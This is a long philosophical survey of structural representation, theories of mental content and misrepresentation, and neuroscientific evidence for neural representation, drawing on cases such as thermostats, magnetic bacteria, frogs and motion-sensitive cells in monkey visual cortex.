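Many thermostats contain a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes and switches a furnace on or off. The strip is a standard example of a receptor. But its range of shapes also resembles the range of temperatures in structure, since the strip bends more in hotter air. Morgan points out that nobody could use the strip to measure temperature without such a match. Simpler detectors differ only in how finely they measure. A car's oil light has two states and its fuel gauge has many, but Morgan sees no reason to treat only the gauge as having a structure that matches its target.

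Morgan then compares Dretske's theory, on which a receptor is part of a system because of what it responds to, with one from the psychologist Randy Gallistel. For Gallistel, one system represents another if it matches the other in structure, causal relations maintain the match, and the system uses the match to guide behaviour. Morgan considers the two theories equivalent, because whatever varies reliably with something else also matches it in structure. Under both, circadian clocks are representations. These are roughly 24-hour chemical cycles that daylight keeps in step with the day. An exception is the clock of the Somalian cavefish, which has evolved in darkness for millions of years, because its 47-hour cycle doesn't follow anything outside the fish.

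Plants have circadian clocks too. Morgan is willing to call these representations, but he concludes that structural representation is not distinctively mental. He thinks philosophers have confused it with the models people use to remember, imagine and plan.

Morgan's argument for equating structural representations with receptors depends on choosing Gallistel's version of structural representation, which requires changes in the target to cause changes in the vehicle. The groove in the car fails this requirement, because moving a bend in the track doesn't change the groove. Yet Morgan presents the car as one of Ramsey's central examples of a structural representation.

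### Idle relations and inner control

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that a thermostat's resemblance to the temperature does not cause its success. If the strip's shape at 33 degrees were closer to its shape at 17 than to its shape at 34, the resemblance would be gone. The thermostat would still work as long as each temperature produced its own shape and each shape put the furnace in the right state. A map with its places scrambled in this way would be useless.

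This works better for an imaginary thermostat than for an ordinary one. In an ordinary thermostat, the strip closes a contact once it has bent far enough, so a strip that took nearly its 17-degree shape at 33 degrees would turn on the heating in a hot room. To keep the device working, we also have to imagine new wiring, with a separate connection for each shape. Shea gives a clearer example. Suppose vervet monkeys have three alarm calls, and the higher the call, the taller the predator it warns of. If the monkeys just have a separate response to each call, they make no use of the match between pitch and height.

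The second reply is about what controls behaviour. When someone walks across a city by turning left at a church and right at a later crossing, the streets control the walk. When someone else follows satellite navigation, the system's stored map controls much of it. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski think detectors work like the first walker's responses to landmarks. A structural representation is partly independent of its target, so a system can run it forward to work out what would happen on a route it has never taken. They add that, besides controlling behaviour, the inner process must resemble the outer one, and its success must depend on the resemblance.

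### Receptors that seem to meet every condition

Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, replies that some receptors satisfy all four of Gładziejewski's conditions: resemblance, action guidance, decouplability and error detection. He grants that the order of the strip's shapes might play no causal role, but says their order in time does. If the room passes through three temperatures, the strip must pass through the three corresponding states in the same sequence. Otherwise the strip will be in the wrong state at some moment, and the furnace will do the wrong thing. Every working receptor has to match its target in this way.

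Facchin uses two kinds of robot to illustrate decouplability in receptors. DidaBots are simple machines that gather cubes into clusters. Their sensors point sideways, and a robot pushes a cube straight ahead for as long as no sensor detects another one. The other robot, whose control network Inman Harvey and colleagues evolved on a computer, spins on the spot to look for a target that is out of view. It starts spinning because of noise that one unit keeps feeding back to itself. Facchin says that in both cases receptors guide behaviour without contact with the target. But being cut off from a target doesn't make these receptors substitutes for it. A side sensor that detects nothing doesn't stand in for the cube in front of the DidaBot, and nothing in the noisy unit that starts the other robot's search matches where its target is.

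Facchin's smoke detector is a better example. Suppose fires in a building also give off heavy fumes that stay near the floor, where a detector on the ceiling can't sense them. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores charge while the alarm rings and then keeps it ringing for a time after the fire is out. A longer fire produces more fumes and also more charge, so the charge matches the amount of fumes although the device never touches them. If no heat follows, a timer and a heat-sensitive strip switch off the alarm, so the device can correct false alarms. He concludes that the capacitor meets all four conditions but is only a battery for the alarm.

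He also denies that a component's accuracy causing success is enough to make it a representation. His counterexample is Ramsey's firing pin. The less closely the pin follows the trigger, the less reliably the gun fires, so by Woodward's test the match between them causes the gun to work properly.

### Structure within a vehicle and across its states

In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, Facchin calls his earlier argument about receptors "wrongheaded". He now distinguishes several things that philosophers call structural representation. A *structural map* is a single vehicle in which the relations among the parts match those among the parts of the target. In a *structural space*, the whole range of states a device could be in matches a range of conditions, as with a thermometer. In *structural dynamics*, the sequence of states a device goes through matches a sequence of events. Gładziejewski's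 conditions concern structural maps, but Facchin had shown only that receptors match their targets across many states.

This makes the argument from the smoke detector much weaker. At any moment the capacitor holds a single amount of charge, with no parts whose relations could match relations among the fumes. The firing pin also has no inner structure that the gun uses. By contrast, the rat uses three links in its map together to plan a route from A to D in the first maze, and the route works only if all three match corridors.

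So the causal argument still explains how resemblance can matter, but a resemblance doesn't count as a representation just because it causes success. The best argument for distinguishing maps from receptors is that a consumer can use several relations within one vehicle at once. A place cell that fires when the rat reaches a particular spot is a receptor by itself, but the links among many place cells could be a map, provided that something in the brain uses them together.

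Facchin points out that philosophers who find structural similarity in artificial networks usually mean a match between a network's whole space of possible states and the categories it has learned. Such a match holds across the activation vectors for many different inputs, and a thermometer has this kind of match too.

Maley (2026), in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, would draw the contrast less sharply. He argues that structural representations are just analog representations, in which the vehicle varies along with what it represents, as the height of the liquid in a thermometer varies with temperature. Typical analog representations vary along one dimension, and Maley extends the account to more complicated ones such as maps. If he is right, a thermometer and a map represent in the same basic way. But he sets aside whether structural representation is a genuine kind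 of representation, so his argument doesn't answer Ramsey.

### Whether structure carries extra information

Relations within a vehicle might also be valuable because they carry information that its parts don't. Mann (2025), in *Quantifying information in structural representations*, tests this with a simple code. Eight letters stand for eight people, and the sign AB means that A is taller than B. There are 8 × 7 = 56 possible signs. If all are equally likely, each carries log₂ 56, or about 5.8 bits. Someone who learns which two letters a sign contains, but not their order, has narrowed the possibilities to one of 28 pairs and gained log₂ 28, or about 4.8 bits. The order supplies the rest:

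log₂ 56 = log₂ 28 + log₂ 2, and log₂ 2 = 1 bit

The first letter carries log₂ 8 bits and the second log₂ 7, which add up to log₂ 56. This total already includes the information carried by the order because, as Mann observes, anyone who knows which letter is first also knows the order.

The same reasoning applies to maps. Mann imagines a map with four quadrants, at the north, south, east and west, each either red or blue. Sixteen such maps are possible, and six of them have two quadrants of each colour. Suppose someone knows that the map has two of each, and then learns that one red quadrant is to the upper left of the other. Only two of the six maps fit, so this spatial relation carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information.

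Unstructured vehicles can carry this information too, since 56 arbitrary symbols could replace the 56 signs without any loss. Mann argues that any advantage of structured vehicles must therefore lie in how easily a system can process them. Adding a town to a map settles its distance from every other town at once, whereas a list of distances needs a new entry for each. Computational complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory a problem requires grow with its size, may not supply a proof of such an advantage. Theorists generally expect a problem to be equally hard in every reasonable format, with any saving in time offset by greater use of memory, or the reverse. Mann concludes that nobody has yet shown formally that structure helps, and suggests comparing particular algorithms instead.

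In the four-place maze, for example, a rat could do just as well with a list of six routes as with a map. If the corridor between C and D closed and another opened between B and D, a rat with a map could correct the three affected routes by moving one link, but a rat with a list would have to correct each route separately. If an experimenter changed one link and three routes changed together, that would be some evidence of a map.

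### Similarity analysis of activity patterns

Neuroscientists already have a widely used method for measuring structural similarity, *representational similarity analysis*. Mamak and Miłkowski describe it in two steps. Researchers first show a subject a set of pictures, perhaps a banana and an armadillo among them, and record the activity that each one produces. For every pair they compute a dissimilarity:

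dissimilarity = 1 − correlation between the two responses

If the responses to the banana and the armadillo have a correlation of 0.3, their dissimilarity is 0.7. The dissimilarities for all the pairs form a table, or matrix. In the second step, researchers compare this matrix with another, which might come from a different brain area, from people's judgements of how alike the objects are, or from an artificial network. They never compare a picture directly with the response to it.

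Each entry in the matrix is a single number, so it doesn't preserve the spatial layout of an object or the relations between the object and its parts. The measured units, which in brain scans are small blocks of tissue containing many cells, also may not be the ones that other parts of the brain respond to. In the maze example, the method can measure X, the similarity, but not Y, the success. A close match between two matrices therefore doesn't show that anything exploits the similarity.

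Mamak and Miłkowski agree that the method can't identify a representational mechanism on its own, and they offer a theory of what else is needed. They treat vehicle and target as two *classifications*, each with particular items and types to which the items belong. In the strict case, two functions connect them. One, f, takes each type of target to a type of vehicle, and the other, g, takes each particular vehicle b back to a particular target, such that for every type a:

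g(b) is of type a if and only if b is of type f(a)

For a thermostat, f might pair "hot" with "bent", and g might pair each state of the strip with the state of the room at the same moment. The condition then requires that the room was hot if and only if the strip was bent. Mamak and Miłkowski allow looser matches, where the condition has to hold for only some items and types.

A thermostat can satisfy this definition, so the match can't be what makes a mechanism representational. Their theory also requires the mechanism to compare information from several such matches and detect when they conflict. They doubt that a frog's bug detector represents anything, because frogs don't seem to notice any inconsistency when they swallow a dummy. They don't require a vehicle to work without contact with its target, so perception can involve representations while the perceived object is present. Artiga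 and Martínez (2025), in *Editors’ introduction*, suggest reading the paper partly as an answer to Mann. The paper describes a use for structure, but it doesn't show that a structured vehicle would reduce the resources needed for the comparisons.

Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, proposes a more direct test for artificial networks: a relation between vehicles represents a relation between things only if the system has operations that use it. Language models have such an operation in *attention*, the step that carries information between tokens. It computes the dot product of two vectors, multiplying them number by number and adding the results, which measures how closely their directions match. Mallory finds nothing comparable in a plain recurrent network, which compresses all the text so far into a single vector and never computes the relations between the vectors for different words.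 He therefore disagrees with Maley and distinguishes structural from analog representation. On his test, the closeness of the vectors for related words represents a relation between those things only if some later step in the network computes with it.

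## How a stand-in gets its target and how it can be wrong

We can know that a mechanism uses a vehicle without knowing what the vehicle represents. The rat's map in the four-place maze links a to b, b to c and c to d, but it would fit four stations on a railway line equally well. Sánchez, in *Robustness, exploitable relations and history*, treats explaining why a particular state has the content it does as a separate challenge from Ramsey's.

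A theory of content must also allow for error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), philosophers often consider the ability to misrepresent essential to representation. A state can be a belief that today is sunny only if it is false when today is not sunny.

### Why correlation leaves no room for error

The simplest proposal, the crude causal theory, is that a state represents whatever causes it. More precisely, a state R represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F causes every occurrence of R. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Because a fox caused her "cat" state, the theory implies that the state means "a cat or a small fox", so Joan is right. The theory adds the cause of any apparent mistake to what the state represents, so no state is ever wrong. Philosophers call this the *disjunction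 problem*.

The same problem arises for neural networks. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for interpretability researchers, gives the hypothetical example of an activation vector for horses that a picture of a cow at night sometimes triggers. If the vector means whatever it correlates with, it means "horse, or cow at night".

Settling for an imperfect correlation doesn't help. Suppose the vector is active for 100 pictures, of which 90 show horses and 10 show cows at night:

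P(horse | active) = 0.9

P(horse or cow at night | active) = 1

If the content is whatever the activity makes most probable, the network can never be mistaken, because a disjunction is always at least as probable as either of its parts.

Dretske's solution was that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In his terms, a state *indicates* a condition only if the condition holds, so indication cannot be false. But a state can have the function of indicating something and fail to do so, just as a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping.

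### A bacterium with a magnet

Dretske applied this idea to bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets line the cell up with the magnetic field around it, like a compass needle. In the Northern Hemisphere, the Earth's field slopes downwards towards the north, so a cell that swims north also swims down, into water with less oxygen. In the philosophers' version of the case, oxygen kills the bacterium and its internal magnets are its only guide, so someone holding a bar magnet nearby can kill it by leading it up into water with more oxygen.

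Dretske saw that whether this apparent error is a real one depends on the function of the bacterium's magnet. The magnet is wrong if its function is to indicate oxygen-poor water, but right if its function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, because the bar magnet has changed that field. Both descriptions seem to fit the bacterium's evolution. Following the field was useful because it led the bacteria to oxygen-poor water, and the magnet helped them reach that water only by making them follow the field.

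A second sense, such as a light sensor, wouldn't settle what the bacterium's inner state represents, since the state might then indicate "local magnetic north or reduced light". Dretske suggested that a creature's states have determinate content only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, so that no fixed list of signals could be the content instead. The bacterium would fail this requirement, but so would inborn perceptual systems, and Dretske later seems to have dropped it as a general requirement.

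Real magnetic bacteria are more complicated. The American Society for Microbiology's *How Magnetotactic Bacteria Power Biomedical Innovation* explains that magnetism helps some of them stay where there is neither too much oxygen nor too little, and it quotes a biologist who says the reason for the behaviour isn't fully known. *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) reports that in the laboratory the bacteria swim along the field in response to high oxygen, so magnetism isn't their only guide, and that some from the Northern Hemisphere swim south. The magnet's function is therefore partly a question for biologists, but the simple version is still useful for comparing theories.

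### What the consumer needs

For Ruth Millikan, a representation stands between a *producer*, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it. Its content is the condition that has to hold for the consumer to perform its function in the normal way. "Normal" here doesn't mean usual. It means the way in which earlier consumers of the same kind performed the function when doing so helped them to survive and reproduce. For the bacterium, the theory works as follows:

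1. The consumer is the apparatus that propels the cell, and its function is to bring the cell to oxygen-poor water.
2. On the occasions that helped the cell's ancestors survive, this apparatus drove them in the direction the magnet gave.
3. This worked because oxygen-poor water lay in that direction.

The content is therefore that oxygen-poor water lies this way, and the bar magnet makes the representation false. The philosopher David Papineau argues similarly in *Teleosemantics* that a representation's biological function is to guide behaviour to suit certain conditions, and that those conditions are its content.

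Millikan's theory also helps explain how a representation gets its target. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. A splash corresponds to danger at the place and time it is made, so its place and time determine which situation it is about. Similarly, the magnet's target is the water around the cell at that moment. A splash can mean danger even if most splashes are false alarms, provided that enough were accurate for diving to be worthwhile.

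### What the producer responds to

Karen Neander instead determines what a state represents by looking at the system that produces it. On her theory, a sensory state represents the cause that the sensory system has the function of responding to, and a system can have this function only if evolution selected it for being sensitive to that cause. Oxygen-poor water has never turned a bacterium's magnet, so evolution can't have selected the magnet for sensitivity to it. On this theory, the magnet's state must therefore be about magnetism.

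Neander adds a clause to deal with chains of causes. When we see a chair, both the chair and the light it reflects cause our visual state. Evolution selected our eyes for responding to light as a means of responding to objects, not the other way round, so we represent the chair. It isn't obvious how this clause applies to the bacterium. If responding to the field at the cell is a means of responding to the Earth's magnetism, the bacterium's internal magnet represents geomagnetic north, and a bar magnet held nearby causes an error. If it isn't, the internal magnet represents the local field, and does so correctly even near the bar magnet. Neander offers her theory for sensory and perceptual representations, so she need not accept that it covers a bacterium.

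Neander and Millikan differ more clearly on the frog that snaps at flies. Millikan takes the frog's state to mean that there is frog food at a certain place, while Neander takes it to mean that something small, dark and moving is there, because the frog's eyes don't respond to nutritional value. If the frog snaps at a pellet, its state is false according to Millikan but true according to Neander. Neander's theory does allow other errors, such as when frogs with damage to a brain area called the thalamus try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs, which are not small, dark, moving things.

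### What explains success at a task

Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) starts with what the whole system achieves. A *task function* is an outcome that the system produces robustly, meaning in response to different kinds of input and in a range of relevant conditions. The system must also produce this outcome either because doing so in the past helped to preserve the behaviour, through evolution, learning or the organism's own survival, or because somebody designed the system to do so.

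An internal state then represents the condition whose correlation with the state directly explains how the system performs its task functions. For states such as the rat's map, a match in structure can take the place of the correlation. The correlation doesn't have to be strong. Shea requires only that, within some region, a's being in state F changes the probability that b is in state G, and always for the same underlying reason:

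P(Gb | Fa) > P(Gb), or P(Gb | Fa) < P(Gb)

Shea's example is a toy that moves along a line and stops at a charging point. One register, r, tracks the toy's position, and another, t, holds the position of the charging point. The toy computes

δ = t − r

and keeps moving until δ is zero. If the charging point is at 10 and the toy is at 4, δ is 6 and the toy moves forward. Now suppose that a fault makes r three units too high. The toy stops at 7, where r reads 10, and doesn't recharge. The failure is explained by r's misrepresentation of the toy's position.

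The register r also correlates with things other than position, such as the brightness where the toy stands if light falls on the bench from one side. But the correlation with brightness helps explain how the toy reaches the charger only if we add that brightness varies with position. The correlation with position helps explain this without that addition, so r represents position.

By the same reasoning, the bacterium's magnet represents the direction of oxygen-poor water, because its correlation with the magnetic field explains the cell's success only if we add that the field slopes towards such water. However, a bacterium guided by magnetism alone may not have a task function, because it may not produce its outcome robustly in Shea's sense. Similarly, a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't do so robustly, though it would if it also responded to light.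 Real magnetic bacteria also respond to oxygen, so the case that they represent something is stronger.

### The object acted on and the object that fits

For Gładziejewski, the target of the car's groove is the track the car is on, and the content is the track that the groove fits. For the bacterium, the target is the water around it, and the content is water in which oxygen decreases in the direction the magnet points. Following Bickhard, he counts an action as successful if it helps keep the organism far from thermodynamic equilibrium, which roughly means alive. His account and Millikan's therefore agree about the bar magnet, but hers relies on what helped the cell's ancestors, while his relies on what would help the cell now.

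If success alone determined content, the content would be too broad. The groove-steered car could cross an empty car park without hitting anything, but its groove doesn't represent a car park. Gładziejewski can exclude this case because he also requires success to depend on resemblance, and in a car park the shape of the groove doesn't matter. The bacterium's magnet fails this requirement because it has no inner structure that matches the water. We can use his distinction only to say what the magnet's content would be if it were a representation.

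### Where the verdicts differ

Two more cases help separate the theories. In one, someone moves the cell to the Southern Hemisphere, where the Earth's field slopes upwards towards the north, so the cell swims up into oxygen. In the other, the cell is in northern water but its magnet has the wrong polarity, so it swims south and up.

| What the magnet represents | Bar magnet | Southern Hemisphere | Reversed magnet |
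|---|---|---|---|
| The direction of oxygen-poor water (Millikan, Shea, Gładziejewski) | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| The direction of geomagnetic north (one reading of Neander) | Mistaken | Correct | Mistaken |
| The direction of the local field (the other reading of Neander) | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |

Only the cell with the reversed magnet has a faulty part. If the magnet represents oxygen-poor water, a cell that works perfectly can also misrepresent because its surroundings have changed. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, however, describes misrepresentation as a kind of malfunction.

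Which answer is best depends partly on what we want content to explain. Neander argues that scientists who study vision need to know which visible features the frog's brain picks out, and "small, dark and moving" describes those features. Others want to explain why actions fail. In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski describe a student, Alice, who waits at a stop for a bus without knowing it has been cancelled. Her behaviour looks irrational unless we attribute a false belief to her. The bacterium isn't rational, but we can similarly ask why it swims to its death, and we can't answer by saying that it was right about the local field.

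The role of a stand-in gives another reason to treat oxygen-poor water, rather than the magnetic field, as the target. A stand-in is useful to a consumer that has no contact with the target. The magnet is in direct contact with the field, so no stand-in for the field is needed. If the magnet stands in for anything, it stands in for the water that the cell hasn't reached.

This preference has a counterintuitive consequence, which Paul Pietroski illustrates with imaginary creatures called kimus. A mutation makes them respond to red, and they climb a hill every morning because they like seeing red. This happens to keep them away from snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the kimus' inner state means that there are no snorfs in that direction, even if no living kimu could recognise a snorf. Pietroski finds this absurd, since a kimu would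 happily walk up to a red flag in a crowd of snorfs. Millikan accepts the result, and Shea says that if kimus are as simple as the systems he studies, they do represent the snorf-free direction. He thinks our intuitions about such cases come from imagining creatures that consciously see red.

### Whether functions are determinate enough

Jerry Fodor argued that functions are too indeterminate to fix content. Suppose that, where frogs live, all flies are small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things are flies. Snapping at one is as useful as snapping at the other, so it seems natural selection can't determine which of them the frog's state represents. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that frogs survived because what they caught was nutritious, not because it was small and dark.

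This answers Fodor's version of the objection, but a trait can also help through a chain of effects, and selection then favours it for all of them. In Neander's example, a change in antelopes' haemoglobin increases their oxygen uptake, which lets them move to higher ground, where they find better pasture and become healthier. Likewise, the bacterium's magnet turned with the field, took the cell downwards, kept it away from oxygen and so let it reproduce. Millikan's and Neander's theories each pick out one link in the chain, but we can't tell from the history of selection which theory to use.

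Another worry is that consumer-based content will be absurdly detailed. A frog benefits from catching a fly only if the fly isn't infected and no crow is about to eat the frog, so the frog's state might have to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the frog's visual system receives no signals that carry information about infections or crows, so it can't have the function of producing states that correspond to such a specific condition. This reply gives the producer some influence over content, which brings her theory closer to Neander's. Shea answers that causal explanations don't normally list every obstacle that was absent.

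Shea concludes that the frog's state remains indeterminate between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", and suggests the label "something flyish". The bacterium's magnet might similarly represent "oxygen-poor water" or "safe water". This indeterminacy seems tolerable, because under either description the magnet misrepresents when someone uses a bar magnet to lead the cell to its death. Whether the magnet represents oxygen or the local magnetic field matters more, because that determines whether there is an error at all.

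### Functions without evolution

Learning can also give a system functions. People who put on goggles that shift their view by 15 degrees at first miss what they reach for, then adjust over a series of attempts. The adjusted movements have the function of reaching the target because feedback from successful reaches preserved them. A learned function can even conflict with evolution. A rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate the reward centres of its own brain acquires a task function that does nothing for its survival.

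On Shea's account, an organism's own survival can also confer functions. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line until it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, then tumbles and swims off in a random direction. Tumbling has kept the cell alive, which partly explains why it can tumble now. Deliberate design confers functions too, but these depend on what the designer had in mind, so they can't explain how representation arises in the first place.

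*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* applies the idea to trained networks. If training has optimised an activation vector to be active exactly when horses are present, the vector represents horses even if a cow sometimes sets it off. Researchers would then have to find out what training selected for as well as what the finished network does. A commenter on the dialogue objects that whether a perception is mistaken doesn't depend on a history of optimisation. If an observer expects a torch to reveal a horse and it reveals a cow, the observer was wrong. This view is closer to a consumer-based theory, because it places the error in the predictions that a state leads to.

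Some philosophers define function without appealing to history. For Bence Nanay, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Shea objects that almost anything would help in some circumstances, and that a future benefit can't explain why the behaviour happens now. The second objection is less of a problem for Gładziejewski, who wants to explain how a mechanism works, not why it exists. But his notion of function has another weakness. If a part's function is what it contributes now, a jammed steering wheel contributes nothing and has no function, so it can't malfunction. He can still say that the groove is wrong, because a mismatch requires only a standard of success for the car's action.

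The hardest case for historical theories is Swampman, an exact physical copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson that comes into existence by chance. Swampman talks just as Davidson would, but he has no history of selection, so on standard theories that base content on functions, none of his thoughts is true or false. Millikan and Neander think the intuition that his thoughts can be true or false is mistaken, like the idea that there could be water without H₂O. Papineau replies that his theory is about what representation is in the actual world, so an imaginary exception doesn't refute it.

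Shea's theory makes the gap much shorter. He imagines two monkeys that come into existence by chance. One reaches for grapes accurately, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right. At first, he says, neither is really succeeding or failing. Once the first monkey has fed itself for a while, its past successes help explain why it still reaches as it does, and its states begin to have content.

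If only evolution could give a magnet a function, a bacterium that came into existence in this way would have a magnet without one. By Gładziejewski's standard, the bacterium's actions could succeed or fail from the start. On Shea's view, they could do so only after swimming to oxygen-poor water had helped keep the cell alive, and only if the cell reached that water robustly. If either historical view is right, two physically identical systems can differ in what they represent, so examining a brain or network as it is now can't always settle the content of its states.

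## What counts as evidence of representation in brains

Neuroscientists rarely know the full history of selection and learning behind a brain state. They can record its activity, compare this with what an animal sees and does, and sometimes change it. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the resulting evidence into four kinds: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. In their running example, an experimenter shows people apples, records their brain activity and notes which apples they eat. Four variables describe the experiment:

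- s, the feature of interest, is the apple's ripeness.
- n, a nuisance feature, is anything else that might explain the results, such as the apple's colour.
- r is the neural response that may represent ripeness.
- b is the behaviour, eating the apple or leaving it.

### Measuring the match between response and feature

A response is *sensitive* to ripeness to the extent that someone could infer ripeness from it. It is *specific* to ripeness to the extent that ripeness explains why the response varies. It is *invariant* to colour if, among equally ripe apples, it doesn't depend on colour. In terms of entropy, H, and mutual information, I:

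sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

Here I(n; r | s) is the information the response gives about colour to someone who already knows how ripe the apple is. All three measures run from 0 to 1. To find out whether a response depends on ripeness only because ripeness goes with colour, Pohl and colleagues also measure sensitivity among apples of the same colour:

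conditional sensitivity = I(s; r | n) / H(s | n)

Suppose that most ripe apples are red and most unripe ones are green, and that an experimenter records from four hypothetical cells. The table shows the probability of each kind of apple and the probability that each of the first three cells fires in response to it. The fourth, the mixed cell, always fires, but at a different rate for each kind.

| Apple | Probability | Colour cell | Ripeness cell | Mismatch cell | Mixed cell (spikes per second) |
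|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe, red | 0.4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 40 |
| Ripe, green | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 30 |
| Unripe, red | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 20 |
| Unripe, green | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 |

Half the apples are ripe, so H(s) is one bit. When the colour cell fires, the apple is red and therefore ripe with a probability of 0.8, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The same amount remains when the cell is silent. Its sensitivity to ripeness is therefore (1 − 0.72) / 1 = 0.28. The other scores follow in the same way:

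| Cell | Sensitivity to ripeness | Specificity to ripeness | Invariance to colour | Conditional sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Ripeness | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Mismatch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed | 1 | 0.58 | 0 | 1 |

An experimenter who ignored colour could mistake the colour cell for a ripeness detector, but among apples of one colour its response carries no information about ripeness. The mixed cell has perfect sensitivity but lower specificity, because some of its variation reflects colour. The mismatch cell fires when an apple has an unusual colour for its ripeness. Its response alone carries no information about ripeness, but someone who also knows the colour can work out the ripeness exactly. Pohl and colleagues discuss a case with this structure and conclude that such a response represents the combination of the two features, not either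 one separately.

High sensitivity to a stimulus is, on its own, weak evidence that a brain state represents it. Information about a stimulus cannot increase as it passes along a causal chain, so no later visual area can carry more information about what an object is than the eyes supply. Later areas do tend to be more specific to complex features and more invariant to things like the object's orientation. Low sensitivity doesn't rule out representation. A novice may often be wrong when representing a tree as a beech, so the novice's state is a poor guide to the species.

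Researchers can also use these measures to challenge a claim of representation. Cells in the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, respond to how many items an animal perceives. In some experiments their response doesn't depend on low-level visual features or on whether the animal sees or hears the items. But one brain-scanning study found that the number to which a parietal area responded most strongly depended on the size of the items, so the area might represent a mixture of number and size. Pohl and colleagues suggest that it may represent number specifically only when a task requires this.

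The same criteria can also apply to features that are not in the environment. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, apply them to a person's uncertainty about, say, the tilt of a blurred pattern. Researchers must first estimate the uncertainty from the pattern or the person's behaviour, and then look for a neural response that varies with it.

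### Information, usability and use

*Functionality* means that later processes use the response as a source of information about the feature. It has no formula because use is a causal relation, whereas the other measures describe only correlations. In the apple experiment, activity might spill over from r into a neighbouring area that has no part in the decision. That area's activity would then predict both the apple's ripeness and the person's choice without influencing the choice.

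Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, describe cells in the visual cortex that respond consistently to differences between the two eyes' images even when the light parts of one image are dark in the other. People who look at such images see no coherent depth, so the brain apparently doesn't use the information in these cells.

Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels at which researchers talk about representation. At Level 1, the thin sense, a finding of sensitivity is enough. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that the system could use. The retina's output contains information about which object is present, but the brain needs several more steps to extract it. Invariance helps make a format usable because a later process can then recognise a cat without first allowing for the angle of view. At Level 3,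 the system must actually use the state, and evidence of functionality is meant to show that it does.

Findings at Level 2 justify an account of how a system could work, while findings at Level 3 justify an account of how it does work. But Level 3 can miss a state that does little now and will matter later, such as the inner state of someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound but has not yet learned the language. In an informal poll that Baker and colleagues held at a neuroscience conference in 2024, some researchers said they thought about representation at a higher level than the one at which they published, but none said the reverse.

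### Changing what a monkey sees

In *Neural Representations Observed*, Thomson and Piccinini (2018) argue that representations are no longer just something theorists posit, because neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate them. They say that for a signal to be a sensory representation, it must carry information about something outside the system. A range of similar signals must also map onto a range of similar external conditions, and the system must use the signals to guide behaviour. One of their examples is the middle temporal area (MT) of the visual cortex, where more than 90% of cells respond selectively to the direction of motion and cells with similar preferred directions lie close together.

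In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) describe experiments that tested what these cells do. They trained five rhesus monkeys to watch a patch of dots on a screen. Some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, and the rest moved at random. After a second or two the dots disappeared and two lights came on, one for each direction. The monkey looked at the light for the direction it had seen, and got a drink if it was right. The experimenters varied the proportion of dots that moved together and defined the monkey's threshold as the proportion at which it answered correctly 82% of the time.

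In one experiment, Newsome and colleagues injected a toxin that destroyed two or three square millimetres of MT on one side of the brain. The next day, the monkey's threshold for judging motion was three to eight times higher on the opposite side of its visual field. Its threshold on the same side as the injection hadn't changed, and it could judge the orientation of stationary stripes as well as ever. The monkey recovered within a week, and further tests suggested that areas outside MT were partly responsible for such recoveries. The experiment shows that MT contributes to judging motion, but Newsome and colleagues note that it doesn't show how, since MT might merely supply a general stimulus to another area that contains the signals about direction.

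They therefore recorded from single MT cells while the monkeys did the task, to test whether the signals in MT were good enough to support the monkeys' judgements. For each cell, they imagined a second cell that was identical except that it preferred the opposite direction, and they assumed that the decision would follow whichever of the two fired more. By this rule, one cell reached 82% correct when 4.4% of the dots moved together, while the monkey needed 6.1% on the same trials. A single cell thus carried enough information, in a simple enough format, to account for the monkey's performance, which is evidence at Level 2.

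To test whether the monkeys use these signals, the experimenters placed an electrode in a cluster of MT cells that shared a preferred direction. On half the trials, they passed a weak current through it while the dots were visible. According to Thomson and Piccinini, the current biased the monkeys towards reporting motion in that cluster's preferred direction. A general stimulus to some other area wouldn't favour that direction. The current also stopped before the monkey reported its choice, so it didn't simply drive the eyes towards a light.

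Many MT cells respond to depth as well as direction. *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, a later study, reports on stimulation at 102 sites in three monkeys that were judging direction. In two of the monkeys, stimulating sites that were not selective for depth strongly biased judgements, but stimulating depth-selective sites had little or no effect. Some cells in MT may therefore carry information about direction that contributes little to the decision, so evidence of use at some sites doesn't automatically extend to the rest.

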